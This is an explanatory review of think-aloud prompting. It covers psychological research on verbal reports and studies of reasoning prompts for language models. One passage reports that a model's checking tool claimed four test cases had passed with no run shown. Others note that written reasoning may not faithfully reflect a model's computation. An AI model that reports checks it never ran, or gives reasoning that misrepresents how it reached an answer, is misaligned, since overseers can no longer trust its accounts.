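# Think-aloud prompting of language models: how putting reasoning into words shapes it, and how far the words can be trusted

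## Thinking aloud in people and written reasoning in language models

Think-aloud prompting means asking a language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives, to write out its reasoning as it works toward an answer. The name comes from the think-aloud protocol, in which psychologists ask people to say what is on their mind while doing a task, without asking them to explain it. People use these prompts because models often answer hard questions better when they write down intermediate steps, and because the steps appear to show how the model reached its answer.

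Long before language models existed, psychologists disagreed about whether asking people to think aloud changes their thinking, and whether people describe that thinking accurately. Researchers now ask the same questions about language models, and much of the vocabulary they use comes from that dispute.

The dispute goes back to introspection, a method in which early psychologists trained observers to describe their own minds. Behaviourists rejected the method, and for decades many psychologists distrusted anything subjects said about their own thinking. Researchers returned to verbal reports when they built the first computer models of thought. Recordings of people thinking aloud informed the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961 as a model of human problem solving (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling up the think-aloud method*).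 Such studies often had only one or a few participants, because transcribing and coding the recordings took so much work.

### What people can put into words

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) set out the theory that still organises the field. It proposed treating a spoken report as behaviour that a theory has to explain, like a reaction time or an eye movement, rather than as a direct observation of the mind. Psychologists who use spoken reports as evidence therefore need a theory of how people produce them.

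One account of what people can report about their thinking starts from memory. Short-term memory holds the few items a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar chunks at a time. Long-term memory holds far more, but a person has to bring an item back into short-term memory before reporting it. While people work, they can say what they are attending to, and afterwards they can say whatever they still hold in short-term memory or manage to retrieve. They can only guess at anything they never attended to.

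Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head while thinking aloud might say "twenty-four times six, one forty-four; twenty-four times thirty, seven hundred and twenty; eight sixty-four". If they already think of the numbers as words, they only have to say those words aloud. Ericsson and Simon call this Level 1 verbalisation, and they expected it neither to change the calculation nor to slow it down.

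Another person might picture the sum in columns and have to put that picture into words before speaking, such as "there's a 144 on the top line, and the 720 goes under it". This translation is Level 2. It takes time, and the speaker may leave parts of the picture out when the arithmetic gets hard, but the calculation should follow the same steps.

Level 3 begins when the instruction requires extra work on the thoughts themselves. A person told "Tell me why you split 36 into 30 and 6" has to look for a reason, which may have played no part in the calculation. "Tell me only when you carry a digit" requires the person to check each thought against a description. In both cases the person is doing a second task, and its results take up attention along with those of the calculation. This leads to Ericsson and Simon's central claim that verbalising changes thought only when it requires information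 the thinker would not otherwise have attended to.

Even a perfect Level 1 report leaves a great deal out. Most adults retrieve the answer to four times six from long-term memory in one step, so they can't report how they got it. Ericsson and Simon estimated that reports capture steps of roughly a second or two. Practice makes reports less detailed, because people no longer need to attend to each step of a skill. They compare the change to compiling a computer program, which makes it faster and hides its intermediate results. A beginner can therefore often report steps that an expert no longer notices. People also tend to fall silent when a problem absorbs them most. For these reasons, Ericsson and Simon held that gaps in a protocol do not discredit what it contains.

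The wording of a question matters as much as its timing. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether someone used a particular subgoal, X. A "yes" to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" is weak evidence, since a person could say it without consulting any memory of the work. Naming X in reply to "Did you use any subgoals?" is stronger evidence, and mentioning an attempt to get X during the task, unprompted, is the strongest of the three. Ericsson and Simon add that a leading question can hint at which aspects of the task are important, and so change what the person does next.

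They supported the theory with experiments that compared people who thought aloud with people who worked silently. In one, from 1973, 40 people thought aloud while learning which of two letters on a slide was the correct one, and 20 did the same task silently. The talkers solved as many problems but took about 50 per cent longer, which fits Level 2. Asking people to explain their choices had a different effect. Gagné and Smith had people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs, and asked some of them to give a reason for every move. These people later solved a larger version in fewer moves and less time than the others. Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment and found that people who stated their reasons silently reduced their moves by as much. The benefit evidently came mainly from having to find reasons rather than from speaking.

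In Ericsson's own study of a sliding-tile puzzle, however, people who thought aloud made more moves on the first few problems than people who worked silently, as though they planned less. Ericsson and Simon attributed this to other differences between the two conditions, such as having to type each move into a computer, but admitted that they could not determine the cause from the experiment.

### Reactivity and veridicality

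*The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) distinguishes two ways a verbal report can go wrong. The first is reactivity, in which the request to report changes the thinking or its result. This change may show in the answers or only in the time they take. The second is a lack of veridicality, in which the report does not match the thinking it describes. The speaker may leave out thoughts that occurred (errors of omission) or report thoughts that did not occur (errors of commission).

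The multiplication shows that either problem can occur without the other. Some people would notice that 24 is 30 minus 6 and 36 is 30 plus 6, so the product is 900 minus 36, again 864. If such a person says "I took nine hundred and subtracted" without mentioning what they noticed, the report has an omission. If they later describe the column method from school because that is how one multiplies, the report contains a fabrication, which will look convincing because the column method gives the right answer. Neither error involves reactivity, because the person calculated as they would have in silence. A request to talk might also lead someone to use the column method instead of the shortcut. Their report could then be accurate even though the request had changed their thinking.

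Russo and colleagues regarded commission as usually the more serious error, because an analyst cannot tell an invented step from a real one and treats both as data. They also pointed out that reactivity is easier to test for in practice than veridicality. To detect reactivity, an experimenter can add a silent control group that does the same task without being asked to talk, then compare accuracy and speed. Checking veridicality requires a second record of the same thinking as it happens, and for people hardly any such record exists. Eye movements and the visible moves in a puzzle come closest, but they carry much less detail than speech.

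### The objection that people guess at their own reasons

Three years before Ericsson and Simon's article, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. They proposed that when people explain why they did something, they judge which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than recalling what went on in their minds. Their explanations are right when the true cause happens to be a plausible one.

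In their best-known demonstration, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it might have played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

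A second case comes from Norman Maier's 1931 experiments. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone was stuck, he walked about the room and casually set one cord swinging. The person typically tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum within 45 seconds. When asked how the idea had come to them, people said things like "It just dawned on me", and fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even after persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. They all credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

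Nisbett and Wilson's main evidence for shared theories came from people who had not taken part in the experiments. They and other researchers described several of the experiments to these people and asked them to predict how they or others would respond. The predictions closely resembled the participants' mistaken reports. If a participant's account matches what a stranger would guess, there is no reason to suppose that the participant drew on private knowledge.

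They acknowledged several limits to the work. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to go wrong. A shopper might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A cause that doubles the frequency of an answer may still be only one of several, so a participant who names another is not necessarily mistaken. The studies also did not rule out that people could sometimes be accurate, for instance if an experimenter interrupted them in mid-thought.

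Ericsson and Simon based their reply on that last point. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their mental operations. Ericsson and Simon observed that these are exactly the things their own theory says people can report. Participants in the disputed studies were asked about other things, often after a delay. They could answer many of the questions from general knowledge, so they had little motive to search their memories. Some questions had no answer in memory. For example, people in one experimental group cannot remember why they behaved differently from people in another group, because nobody made that comparison during the experiment. The pendulum study also looks different in detail, because the people who failed to mention the hint had described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone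 who recalled more than one step also recalled the hint.

Ericsson and Simon's reply successfully defends concurrent reports of what a person has in mind. It does much less for explanations of why a person chose one thing over another, which they did not really try to defend. They also conceded that they could only speculate about what a better-designed question would have revealed, since none of the disputed studies had recorded what participants attended to. Both sides can accept that the position of the stockings influenced shoppers who never thought about position. A complete and honest think-aloud protocol from one of those shoppers would have omitted the cause of the choice.

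### How much talking changes the work

Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts which tasks should be safe from reactivity, and Russo and colleagues tested those predictions. They had 24 students work on four kinds of problem. Each student talked while solving one kind, worked silently on another, and described their thoughts after each problem in the other sessions, with the pairings rotated across students. Under the theory, anagrams and choices between two gambles should have been safe, since people handle both in words or numbers. Visual pattern puzzles (Raven's matrices) were riskier because talkers would have to translate pictures into words. Mental addition of three three-digit numbers was also riskier because talking might displace partial sums from short-term memory.

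| Task | Expected from the theory | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time, silent to aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | Safe | No reliable change | 14.2 to 20.4 seconds |
| Choosing between gambles | Safe | Up 20 percentage points | 33.8 to 41.2 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | At risk | No reliable change | 35.8 to 38.4 seconds |
| Mental addition | At risk | Down 14 percentage points | 14.8 to 15.9 seconds |

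The theory was right about anagrams and addition, apart from the slower pace, and wrong about the other two tasks. Russo and colleagues suggested several causes, but warned that they were speculating after the fact. Talking may use up mental capacity that addition needs. People who know that an experimenter will hear their mistakes may try harder, which could explain the result for the gambles, a tedious multiplication task that invites shortcuts. Hearing one's own voice may help to keep a partial result in memory, and talking through a method may give people a chance to improve it. Each figure in the table comes from only six students, so the exact sizes of the effects are unreliable. The advice to include a silent control in every study, and never to assume that a task is safe, has held up better.

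In the same experiment, when students described their thoughts after finishing, with only their own answer in front of them, their reports contained 25 per cent fewer statements than live reports for addition and 74 per cent fewer for the matrices. Showing them the original problem again restored much of the missing detail, but Russo and colleagues suspected that students were then partly reconstructing how one would solve such a problem. They suspected this most for addition and the gambles, where a known procedure makes reconstruction easy.

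Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who did the matching task silently. The correlation between plain thinking aloud and performance was r = −.03 (0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one), which they could not distinguish from zero. This held after they accounted for whether a task was mainly visual. Procedures that asked people to describe or explain their thoughts improved performance relative to working silently. All the procedures tended to make people slower.

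This strongly supports the distinction Ericsson and Simon drew between saying and explaining, even allowing for Ericsson testing his own theory. But an average near zero does not show that thinking aloud is harmless on every task, because a gain on gambles and a loss on addition would largely cancel out. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review of how people react to questions about their own thinking, describe one exception. Older adults who thought aloud on Raven's matrices gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on average, although nobody had asked them to explain anything. Younger adults showed no such gain, and thinking aloud did not affect the study's other tasks, which included mental multiplication. The researchers tested one explanation, that talking helps older people ignore irrelevant information, and found no support for it. Psychologists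 have also reported that people do some tasks worse after or while putting them into words, an effect known as verbal overshadowing.

### Recent studies of people

Automatic transcription and language models have removed much of the labour that kept think-aloud studies small. Wurgaft and colleagues recruited 700 people to play the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. While playing, 640 thought aloud and the other 60 were not asked to. A speech recogniser transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the combinations the player had tried. Coding the usable trials by hand would have taken about 816 hours, while the language model took under two hours and cost $74. It agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

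The talkers solved 49 per cent of the problems and the silent players 53 per cent of the same problems, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). The talkers also took significantly longer, at 125 seconds a problem against 118. To see whether talking had changed how people reasoned, Wurgaft and colleagues compared which problems each group found hard. The talkers' difficulty ranking matched the silent players' (r = 0.79) about as well as it matched other talkers' (r = 0.83), which suggests that talking had not changed their reasoning much. With only 60 silent players, however, a modest loss of accuracy remains quite possible. It was also hard to get people to think aloud. An automatic detector prompted anyone who fell quiet, but about a fifth of the recordings still contained nothing relevant to the game. After exclusions, 541 talkers remained.

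Smaller studies found similar results. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, gave 99 people trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after passing the person in second (the tempting answer is first), and detected no effect of thinking aloud on their scores. Garg, Shelat and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the black box*, asked 111 students to let their minds wander for 15 minutes aloud and 15 minutes in silence. Only three of 21 qualities of thought and one of 18 topics differed between the sessions. One of the qualities was how private the thoughts were, and the topic was love, partners and sex. Some thoughts seem to change or go missing when somebody is listening.

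None of this bears directly on veridicality, but two studies of risky choice come closer. Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, collected 44,038 transcripts of people thinking aloud about gambles, each paired with the choice the person made. Using a language model to analyse the transcripts, they predicted behaviour better than classic theories of choice or neural networks did. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, had a language model propose formulas for how each of 72 people made such choices, once from the choices alone and once from both choices and transcripts. The formulas based on both fitted unseen choices better on average, and for 69.4 per cent of the people the best formula was of a different type from the best one based on choices alone.

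So what people say while deciding contains information about the decision that their choices alone do not reveal. They may still describe the decision incorrectly. Someone already leaning towards the safer gamble, for reasons they have not noticed, may give reasonable arguments for caution, and those arguments would predict the choice very well.

### How a language model produces written reasoning

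A language model works with tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The text a user gives it is called the prompt. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a new list for each token, called a hidden state, mixing in information from the tokens before it. The model uses the latest token's hidden state from the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then selects one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the procedure.

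A model produces all its text through this loop. When it works towards an answer in writing, researchers call the text between the question and the answer a chain of thought. A user can ask for one with a phrase such as "think step by step". Reasoning models produce one without being asked, because their developers have trained them to write at length before answering. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of text that led to high scores more likely. If the grader looks only at the final answer, training favours whatever text helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, whether or not that text accurately describes the model's computation.

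Researchers speak of the faithfulness of a chain of thought where psychologists speak of the veridicality of a report. The parallel is useful as long as one remembers that Ericsson and Simon trusted concurrent speech because they had a theory that it came from a small store of attended items, which people can voice with little effort. Nobody designed language models around such a store. Each hidden state consists of thousands of numbers, while each step outputs only a single token. The three levels of verbalization may still help in comparing prompts, since "say what you are thinking" and "justify every step" are different requests to a model too. But they don't guarantee that either request will bring out what the model computed.

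Another difference is that a language model's written words become part of the input to every later step, whereas a person's speech in a good think-aloud study is a by-product. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 would get to 864 without speaking. The experimenter hopes that speaking doesn't affect the calculation, but it always does to some extent, since people hear themselves and a spoken 144 may be easier to remember. A model that answers at once has to get from the question to the first token of "864" in one pass through its layers. A model that first writes "24 × 6 = 144" and "24 × 30 = 720" can use both products when it computes the total, and has made many more passes by then. If someone changes the 144 to 154 before the model goes on, it will compute the rest from text containing 154, and may well answer 874. Telling a model to answer immediately is the nearest equivalent of a silent control,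 but a silent person can still work out 144 and hold it in mind, while the instruction stops the model from writing it down.

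## Prompts modelled on human thinking

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues found that language models solved more problems when the prompt included worked examples with the steps written out. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues soon got a similar effect without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" after the question, now the best-known request for written reasoning. This prompt doesn't specify what the steps should contain, and the model gets no feedback except its own text.

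Asking for step-by-step reasoning mattered most when models tended to answer at once, and many now write out their working unprompted. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) compared plain and step-by-step prompts on Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, asking for steps lowered accuracy slightly, from 80.7 to 78.0 per cent. The plain prompt specified only the format of the last line, so the model could still show its working and probably did. On CRUXEval-O, where the model has to predict the output of a short program, asking for steps raised accuracy from 5 to 26 per cent.

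Researchers have since written longer prompts that tell the model which mental operations to carry out, naming those operations with terms from psychology.

### Naming the steps

*Unlocking Structured Thinking in Language Models with Cognitive Prompting* (Kramer and Baumann, 2024) introduced cognitive prompting, which uses a list of eight operations: goal clarification, decomposition, filtering, reorganisation, pattern recognition, abstraction, generalisation and integration. In the fixed version, the model goes through all eight in order. In the self-chosen version, it picks the most suitable operation for each step and briefly explains its reasoning. The hybrid version adds worked examples, which are summaries of problems the model has already solved correctly this way. In every version, the model writes its reasoning as ordinary text and receives no feedback on it.

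The psychological names only loosely match the instructions. In the fixed prompt for arithmetic, "pattern recognition" tells the model to define its variables, and "generalisation" tells it to solve the equations. Without the names, the prompt is a schoolteacher's routine for word problems: restate the question, list what you know, set up equations, solve them and check.

Kramer and Baumann tested six models of between 7 and 70 billion parameters on GSM8K. Cognitive prompting beat simply asking the question, and the hybrid version did best, reaching 95 per cent with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. When that model chose its own operations, its most frequent sequence was goal clarification, decomposition and pattern recognition, so it evidently did not need all eight operations for most problems. The comparison did not include a plain request to think step by step, so it can't show whether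 the eight operations work better than that request.

Metacognitive prompting, from Yuqing Wang and Yun Zhao (2024), is modelled on metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. As Elenjical and colleagues describe it, the model works through five stages: comprehension, judgement, evaluation, decision and confidence. For a programming problem, their version tells the model to clarify the task, draft a design, criticise the draft, confirm the final code with an explanation, and rate its confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. The model does all of this in one response, so the same process produces both the draft and the criticism, with no outside check.

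Wang and Zhao tested their method mainly on benchmarks of language understanding. Elenjical and colleagues object that such tasks often need little reasoning, which leaves a model little to monitor. Their own prompt takes its three phases, planning, monitoring and evaluation, from the educational psychologist Ann Brown. It gave mixed results with Llama-3-8B, which scored 69.6 per cent on GSM8K, 11 points lower than with the plain request. On CorrectBench, a test of finding and correcting errors, accuracy rose from 52.9 per cent with the plain request to 68.1 with the three-phase prompt, but the step-by-step request reached 75.0. The step-by-step request beat the three-phase prompt on four of six benchmarks.

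With Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the three phases beat the step-by-step request on five of the six benchmarks, each time by less than one percentage point, and lost by six points on the other. On AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, the three phases scored 5.9 per cent and the step-by-step request 4.9. Both scores are very low for a model that solved 74 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems in another study discussed below. Elenjical and colleagues capped each response at 2,048 tokens, which probably cut off most of the model's reasoning before it reached an answer.

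The paper puts more weight on what happens after a mistake. When a Qwen response contained an error, the model went on to improve its answer in 12 of 24 cases with the three-phase prompt and in 7 of 43 with the other prompts, which is the threefold gain in self-correction that the paper reports. With the step-by-step request alone, it did so in 3 of 12 cases, too few to establish a difference from the three-phase prompt. Volunteers also compared 580 pairs of responses without knowing which prompt had produced which. Leaving ties aside, they found the three-phase reasoning more trustworthy in 84 per cent of comparisons. These ratings may partly reflect the look of the text, since a response with a section for checking seems careful whether or not the checking is any good.

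The word "metacognition" can overstate what these prompts do. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers often use the word when a model simply reflects on its output and then revises it, which only loosely matches the word's meaning in psychology.

### Running each operation separately

In *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025) moved the operations out of the main prompt and into separate tools. Software developers often give language models tools such as a calculator or a search engine. The model writes a request, software runs the tool, and the result goes into the model's input. A cognitive tool works the same way, but the tool is a second call to the same model with its own instructions.

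The main model decides which of four tools to use and when. "Understand question" names the concepts involved, extracts the important information and suggests useful techniques. "Recall related" supplies two or three similar problems with full solutions. "Examine answer" looks for errors in the reasoning so far. "Backtracking" finds the first wrong step, identifies the last sound one and suggests how to continue from there. The first three are instructed not to solve the problem themselves. Each tool works from the question and whatever the main model passes to it, and its reply is added to the text from which the main model continues.

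Ebouky and colleagues expected this separation to help in two ways. Giving each tool only the information it needs should reduce interference from earlier text, and letting the model choose its tools means it can skip steps that a problem doesn't require.

### One problem under three protocols

Suppose pens come in packs of 6 and pencils in packs of 8, and someone wants the same number of pens as pencils. What is the smallest number of packs they can buy?

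A person thinking aloud is told only to say what comes to mind. One person might say "six, twelve, eighteen, twenty-four; eight, sixteen, twenty-four; so that's four packs and three packs, seven". Another might see at once that 24 is the number to aim for and say much less. Both reports are acceptable because the instruction does not require any particular content.

Under the fixed version of cognitive prompting, the model first restates the problem and lists the pack sizes. It writes that it needs the total number of packs, lets p be the number of packs of pens and q the number of packs of pencils, and sets up the equation 6p = 8q. The smallest positive whole numbers that satisfy the equation are p = 4 and q = 3, for a total of 7 packs. The model then checks that both sides equal 24. The prompt requires variables and equations, although counting in sixes and eights would also solve the problem.

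With cognitive tools, the main model might first call "understand question", which returns the advice to look for a least common multiple. "Recall related" might return a solved problem about sausages in packs of ten and rolls in packs of eight. The main model uses this material but stops too early and answers 24. If it then calls "examine answer", the tool may reply that 24 is the number of pens, while the question is about packs. "Backtracking" might identify the least common multiple as the last correct step and suggest dividing it by each pack size. The main model does this and gets 7. It could also have answered without calling any tools.

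Of the three, only the first is thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's sense. Most of the prompts in this section prescribe what the reasoning must contain, which puts them at Level 3, where the instruction gives the thinker extra work. These prompts are meant to change the thinking, which psychologists try to avoid, and the studies that Fox and colleagues combined offer some support for this approach. But prescribing the content limits what the written reasoning can reveal. If a model writes a verification step after being told to verify, the step shows that it followed the instruction, but reveals little about whether it would otherwise have checked its answer.

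### What cognitive tools achieved

In their main result, Ebouky and colleagues used cognitive tools to raise GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 26.7 to 43.3 per cent, a gain of 5 problems. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model that was not trained as a reasoning model. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 44.6 per cent. Other models also improved, in results averaged over repeated runs. Llama-3.3-70B went from 13.1 to 29.8 per cent, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B only from 5.8 to 8.8 per cent.

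They also compared the tools with the fixed version of cognitive prompting on 50 mathematics problems.

| Model | Question alone | Cognitive prompting | Cognitive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.6% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9% | 47.1% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.8% | 66.0% | 80.0% |

The tools gave the highest accuracy every time, while cognitive prompting slightly reduced accuracy for the two smaller models. However, the comparison changed several things at once. The model with tools could also write and run Python code, while the model given only the question could not. Its main prompt told it not to give up and not to answer without reasoning, and offered a million-dollar reward for a correct solution. The baseline prompt was just "Solve the math problem", followed by the question.

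The example Ebouky and colleagues print shows why the code matters. Llama-3.1-8B had to find the greatest common divisor of 3339, 2961 and 1491. Without tools, it used a correct method but made a subtraction error and answered 3. With tools, it called "understand question", which suggested splitting each number into prime factors. The model instead wrote a short program using Python's built-in function for greatest common divisors. The program printed the correct answer, 21. "Examine answer" then approved the result and listed four test cases as passed, although the transcript contains no output from running them. The code did the arithmetic, and the two cognitive tools contributed nothing visible to the answer.

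Each of the four cognitive tools, offered on its own, raised Llama-3.3-70B's score by between 22 and 27 points. Recalling solved examples and looking for an error are very different operations, so if they help about equally, much of the benefit may come from something they share, such as the longer main prompt, the extra call or the access to code. The other models gained less, and the best tool differed from model to model.

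### Guidance drawn from successful reasoning

Kramer and Baumann and Ebouky and colleagues chose their operations by hand. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, derived theirs from reasoning that had worked. They drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as selective attention, decomposition and verification, and had GPT-4.1 mark where each one appeared in about 192,000 traces. (They compared the models with people too, which a later section covers.)

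For each type of problem, Li and colleagues then built a chain of seven elements. They started with the element most strongly associated with success among those that open correct traces. They then repeatedly added another element, choosing the one whose link from the previous element was most strongly associated with success. They measured association with normalised pointwise mutual information, which is positive when two things occur together more often than they would by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, turned each chain into written instructions, which went before the problem. Li and colleagues call this test-time reasoning guidance.

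The instructions for dilemmas, problems in which no option satisfies every consideration, have three phases. The model first identifies the values and constraints that conflict. It then combines the considerations, generates alternatives and chooses how to decide between them. Finally, it examines the details that could settle the matter while checking that the whole argument is consistent. The model does all this in one response, without receiving any feedback.

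A chain like this records what accompanies success, which may differ from what causes it. A model may set out a problem more neatly because it can already solve it. So Li and colleagues tested the instructions directly, on 15 models and 11 types of problem. For each combination of model and problem type, they sampled 50 problems, half of which the model had originally answered correctly and half incorrectly, so the test could show harm as well as benefit.

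The five most accurate models gained 5.3 percentage points overall. They gained 9.7 points on ill-structured problems, which lack a clear goal or a known method, and 18.8 on dilemmas, but lost 4 on logic puzzles. The middle five models barely changed, and the weakest five lost 3.6 points on average. DeepScaleR, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost 13.1. Li and colleagues suggest that following a plan while solving a problem is demanding, and that weak models cannot do both. Results for individual models varied a great deal. Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B, one of the weakest five, gained 30 points on dilemmas and lost 36 on story problems.

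The gain on dilemmas is the least reliable of these figures. Dilemmas have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 judged each response against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the guidance. A guided model may have scored better partly because it set out the dilemma as Claude would. Dilemmas also had the longest instructions, at 1,215 words, compared with 344 for story problems. Li and colleagues compared guidance only with no guidance, so their results cannot separate the effect of the chosen elements from that of a long, detailed prompt.

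### Whether structure suits small or large models

Wen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPatterns-21k*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about which models benefit. They took 21,000 pairs of instructions and responses and had GPT-4o write five versions of the thinking that might connect each pair: a free monologue, a decomposition into parts, a series of questions and answers, a debate, and a draft followed by criticism. They then fine-tuned existing models, training them further on these examples. Each model learned to write one kind of thinking before its response, except for a comparison model that learned to respond without any.

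The table gives the results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which a judging model preferred the response over one from an early version of GPT-4.

| Thinking before the response | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 44.3 | 53.6 | 68.0 |
| Free monologue | 32.5 | 31.2 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
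| Decomposition | 21.9 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| Questions and answers | 26.4 | 46.6 | 62.8 | 68.1 |
| Debate | 25.2 | 42.4 | 50.7 | 70.6 |
| Draft and criticism | 30.3 | 39.2 | 62.0 | 71.4 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that models below 30 billion parameters can benefit from most structured formats, while the largest does better with free monologue. On AlpacaEval 2, a broader set of requests, every format did beat no thinking at the three smaller sizes. The Arena-Hard results are more mixed. Free monologue was the best format at three sizes but the worst at 7 billion parameters, where it lowered the score by 13 points. At 32 billion parameters, decomposition lowered the score sharply, but debate and criticism scored within about a point of monologue. The evidence against structure in large models is therefore mostly evidence against this form of decomposition, which made the model fill in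 a rigid outline for every request.

Li and colleagues found that detailed structure helped strong models and hurt weak ones, while Wen and colleagues found that one kind of structure helped some smaller models and hurt the largest. These results are compatible because the experiments differ in almost every respect. Li and colleagues gave models instructions, which a weak model can fail to follow, and most of their models already wrote long reasoning. Wen and colleagues trained the format into models that had not been writing out their thinking, so their small models had no long prompt to follow. Li and colleagues ranked models by accuracy, which put the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 among their strongest, while Wen and colleagues ranked them by size.

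The Think² results give Li and colleagues' account some support, but only when the step-by-step request is the baseline. Compared with that request, the three phases did worse on most benchmarks with Llama-3-8B and made little difference on most with the reasoning model of the same size. Compared with the plain request, they clearly lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy only on GSM8K and raised it on three other benchmarks. Neither study supports a general rule that small models need structure or that large ones should be prompted without it.

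### What produces the gains

A prompt that names mental operations usually also makes the model write more, and some methods call the model many times or let it run code. Any of these could raise accuracy even if the named operations contributed nothing. More text gives the model more intermediate results to build on, extra calls give it more chances to find or correct an answer, and a Python program does arithmetic without mistakes.

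*NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of extra calls most directly. At each step, the main model chooses one of four "neuro lenses", named after networks in the human brain, and one of six "cognitive lenses", based on a theory that treats reasoning as raising and answering questions. The language lens, for instance, looks for ambiguous wording, and a cognitive lens might expose hidden assumptions or check a proposed answer. Each lens is a separate call to the same model, with a prompt that contains the question, a short directive and, if the main model selects it, the output of one earlier step. The main model receives both replies, then either continues or gives a final answer.

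This takes 11 to 39 calls per decision, so Javadov and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods given the same number of calls. In self-consistency, the model answers the question many times and the most common answer is chosen. In iterative refinement, the model repeatedly reconsiders its previous answer. The tests came from CogBench, a set of psychology experiments. In one, a player chooses between slot machines whose payouts gradually change. A score of 0 corresponds to random choices and 1 to average human performance.

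With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, NeuReasoner beat both methods on all six tasks. On a test of reasoning about probabilities it scored 1.60, against 0.82 for self-consistency and −0.80 for iterative refinement. With the 8-billion-parameter version it won four of the six. Extra calls alone evidently do not explain its advantage. But the simpler methods were weak baselines, and on several tasks the larger model did worse with them than with a single ordinary answer. On one slot-machine task the model scored 1.97 with a single answer, 0.08 with self-consistency and 0.75 with iterative refinement. Several scores also come from a single pooled estimate with no measure of uncertainty, and the methods may have generated different amounts of text even with equal numbers of calls.

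The result also does not show that the brain networks matter. The 32-billion-parameter model chose the same neuro lens, the one for structured problem solving, in at least 85 per cent of its steps on every task. Javadov and colleagues removed the lenses one at a time and report that each was useful overall, but a cycle of proposing an answer, checking it and trying again might work equally well if its steps had plainer names.

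The mathematics results raise a different problem, because the system could use a Python interpreter. With NeuReasoner, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 5.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than with its built-in reasoning mode. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.6 per cent unaided, 29.2 with NeuReasoner and 74.4 with its reasoning mode. For this smaller model, the lenses and the interpreter together produced only a small fraction of the improvement that came from training.

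| Method | Compared with | Amount of text | Number of calls | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive prompting | Question alone | Not controlled | No extra calls in the fixed version | Not used |
| Cognitive tools | Question alone; cognitive prompting | Not controlled | Not controlled | Only with the tools |
| Test-time guidance | No guidance | Not controlled | Equal | Not used |
| ThinkPatterns-21k | No thinking; other formats | Similar across formats in training | Equal | Not used |
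| Think² | Plain, step-by-step and metacognitive prompts | Partly, through the step-by-step prompt | Equal in the main test | Not used |
| NeuReasoner | Question alone; two methods with equal calls | Not controlled | Controlled on CogBench | Only in mathematics and coding |

ThinkPatterns-21k comes closest to holding the amount of text constant. The five kinds of thinking in its training data averaged between about 1,200 and 1,500 tokens, so differences in their results probably have more to do with form than with length. Free monologue, which prescribes no operations, usually matched or beat the structured formats. In Think², the step-by-step request often matched or beat the three phases. These comparisons suggest that much of the benefit comes from writing out some reasoning, and that naming the operations adds little on many tasks. Naming them could still help more on dilemmas, where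 Li and colleagues saw their biggest gains and where a model may overlook considerations unless prompted to look for them. Testing this would require a control prompt of the same length and detail, with operations chosen at random from the same list.

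## How written reasoning can shape the answer

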